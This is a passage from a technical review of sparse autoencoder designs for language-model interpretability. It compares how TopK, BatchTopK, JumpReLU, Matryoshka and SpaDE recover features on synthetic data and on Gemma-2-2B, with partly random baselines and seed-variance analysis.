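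Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got a very different ranking from simpler data. They used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all of those were common features.

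Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit allows fewer alternative solutions. But BatchTopK has nearly the same limit, and it can use more latents on inputs with more features, which should help here. The large gap between these similar designs may be due more to how well each SAE trained.

The same researchers also trained the four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data. At $k = 20$, the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. On the same data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first and found JumpReLU level with BatchTopK. The two studies used different training settings and different measures of recovery, and it isn't clear which of these changed the ranking. The ranking also depends on the data, since the basic L1 SAE had the most accurate directions when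 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more.

### Dictionaries that stay partly random

RAVEL can't run on artificial data, because it needs a language model that answers questions. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues therefore built three kinds of partly random SAE:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
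- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B alongside ordinary SAEs, with the same data and settings. The main comparisons cover BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU, and an appendix adds TopK. The table shows averages over three seeds at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and random guessing would score 0.5.

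| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU, soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
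| JumpReLU, frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

In an automated interpretability test, soft-frozen BatchTopK latents scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

The conclusion is well supported for probing and interpretability, but the RAVEL results are more mixed. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to complete failure. Random directions are not enough to change one fact about a city while leaving the others alone. Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAEs, and its directions aren't all that random. Each of them can be written as

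$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it that training can choose freely. A purely random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature. A soft-frozen direction can reach 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is correct, but a latent doesn't need a similarity of 0.8 to affect the model. The "short" latent in the spelling experiments had a large effect with a similarity of only 0.12 to the first-letter direction. The encoder of a soft-frozen SAE can also learn when each latent should fire. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the learned part of each direction from 0.6 to 0.31, and the BatchTopK score on RAVEL falls to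 0.68.

The soft-frozen baseline mostly shows how insensitive RAVEL is to errors in the decoder directions. Much of the random part may have little effect on the later layers. This is still a problem for comparing designs, because one design could have considerably more accurate directions than another and get the same score.

At the other two sites, the test provides little information about any SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and all the baselines scored 0.49–0.51. On Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.53. Across all the study's tables, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on RAVEL and 21 of 30 on single-latent probing.

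TopK's frozen versions also came close to the trained version on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's excellent recovery on their artificial data doesn't carry over to language models. This doesn't quite follow, because if these tests can't detect meaningful features, they can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

The name-swapping experiments separated trained from random dictionaries much better than RAVEL did, probably because each edit could change only two latents, whereas RAVEL's mask can cover any number. Other controls randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on random transformers had latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers.

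### How much depends on the training run

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design after they saw a JumpReLU SAE in ordinary training explain 80% of the variance when only 5% of training was done and most decoder directions had barely moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%. They suspect that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests a less pessimistic reading. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic, TopK SAEs stopped improving their reconstruction by epoch 20. Their decoder directions were then no more similar across seeds than those of random dictionaries, but the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. SAEs may therefore keep learning reproducible directions long after their reconstruction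 stops improving. If that also holds for Gemma, a frontier plot can't show whether an SAE has trained for long enough, and some differences between designs may reflect how far their training had progressed.

Differences between seeds can also obscure differences between designs. The RAVEL scores of the trained SAEs at layer 12 had a standard deviation of almost 0.05 over three seeds. When Chanin repeated the test five times on one fixed SAE, the standard deviation was only 0.001, so most of the variation probably comes from training rather than the test. Chanin also trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the variants, and four of these measured reconstruction. The seven included RAVEL's final score but not SCR, which ranked a different variant first for each seed when five or ten latents were ablated. The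 measures agreed better on very different SAEs, such as BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

The same problem appears outside language. *SynthSAEBench* and Chanin's tests use models that are well studied or need little compute, but *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports steering tests on 15 BatchTopK SAEs for a model of astronomical images. Thirteen of them steered worse than a baseline computed with a single subtraction. The spread between seeds was larger than the effect being tested, so a researcher with only one SAE could have reached either conclusion.

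### The shapes of concept that each encoder can isolate

All the artificial datasets above assume that a feature is a direction with a variable strength. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that some concepts in a neural network have other shapes, and that each activation function can isolate only concepts with certain shapes.

They start by describing an activation function as a *projection*. It replaces the vector of pre-activations $v$ with the closest vector in an allowed set $S$:

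$$g(v) = \underset{\pi \in S}{\arg\min}\ \|\pi - v\|_2^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors in $S$ must also have at most $k$ positive entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a step function, which is also a projection. The set $S$ determines each latent's *receptive field*, the region of activations in which it fires. A latent can detect a concept cleanly only if its receptive field can take the concept's shape.

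A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when $w \cdot x + b$ exceeds a threshold, so it fires for every input on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie along the same axis at strengths 0, 5 and 10, a threshold of 7 isolates the concept at 10, but no such latent can isolate the one at 5, because any latent that fires at 5 also fires at 0 or at 10.

A TopK latent fires only if it outranks most of the others, so its receptive field can be narrower than half the space. If we ignore the biases, doubling an activation doubles every latent's score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so TopK separates concepts by direction rather than magnitude. It also activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

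There is some evidence that language models contain concepts that break these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and features that depend on an activation's magnitude.

The first test used clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stands for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a separable cluster but never got above about 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK had moderate scores on both.

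The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained over 80% of the variance at nearly all settings. But in the denser SAEs, latents for different clusters often fired together.

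To show that a different encoder can do better, the researchers designed SpaDE. Each latent has a location $W_i$ instead of a direction, and fires when the activation is close to it:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, \|x - W_i\|_2^2\big)$$

Sparsemax is the projection onto vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1, so the latents compete but the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE latents got a perfect F1 score on both kinds of cluster in the first test. They also detected parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU latents did worse.

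These tests favour SpaDE because, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, every concept in them excludes the others. In ordinary text, concepts overlap: a sentence can be in French, about nursing and in the past tense at once. Ordinary SAEs suit overlapping concepts because they add up directions. Hindupur and colleagues also measured when latents fire but never ablated one, so their results don't show that SpaDE's latents have cleaner effects on a model's output.

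The argument about receptive fields extends to most of the designs compared earlier. A gated SAE with shared directions in effect applies a threshold to each latent, as does a BatchTopK SAE after training, with or without the nested Matryoshka loss. These designs are therefore limited to flat boundaries and can't isolate the middle concept in the example, although unlike TopK they can use more latents for a concept with more dimensions.

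### What a general claim would need

In tests on artificial data, the best design depended on how the features were structured. TopK recovered independent features best, Matryoshka did best when features formed trees, and SpaDE isolated separate clusters. These results are evidence about Gemma only to the extent that Gemma's features resemble the artificial ones. Nobody knows what mixture of features language models contain, so these tests can't establish that one design is more faithful in general.

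Researchers can make narrower claims without solving this problem by specifying the model, layer, sparsity and kind of concept, training several seeds of each design, and reporting how far each design outperforms its own frozen version. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK and JumpReLU both outperform their frozen decoders by about 0.17 on RAVEL, so there is no sign of a difference between them. Korznikov and colleagues did not run this comparison for gated or Matryoshka SAEs, so the design that scores highest on RAVEL in *SAEBench* lacks this control.
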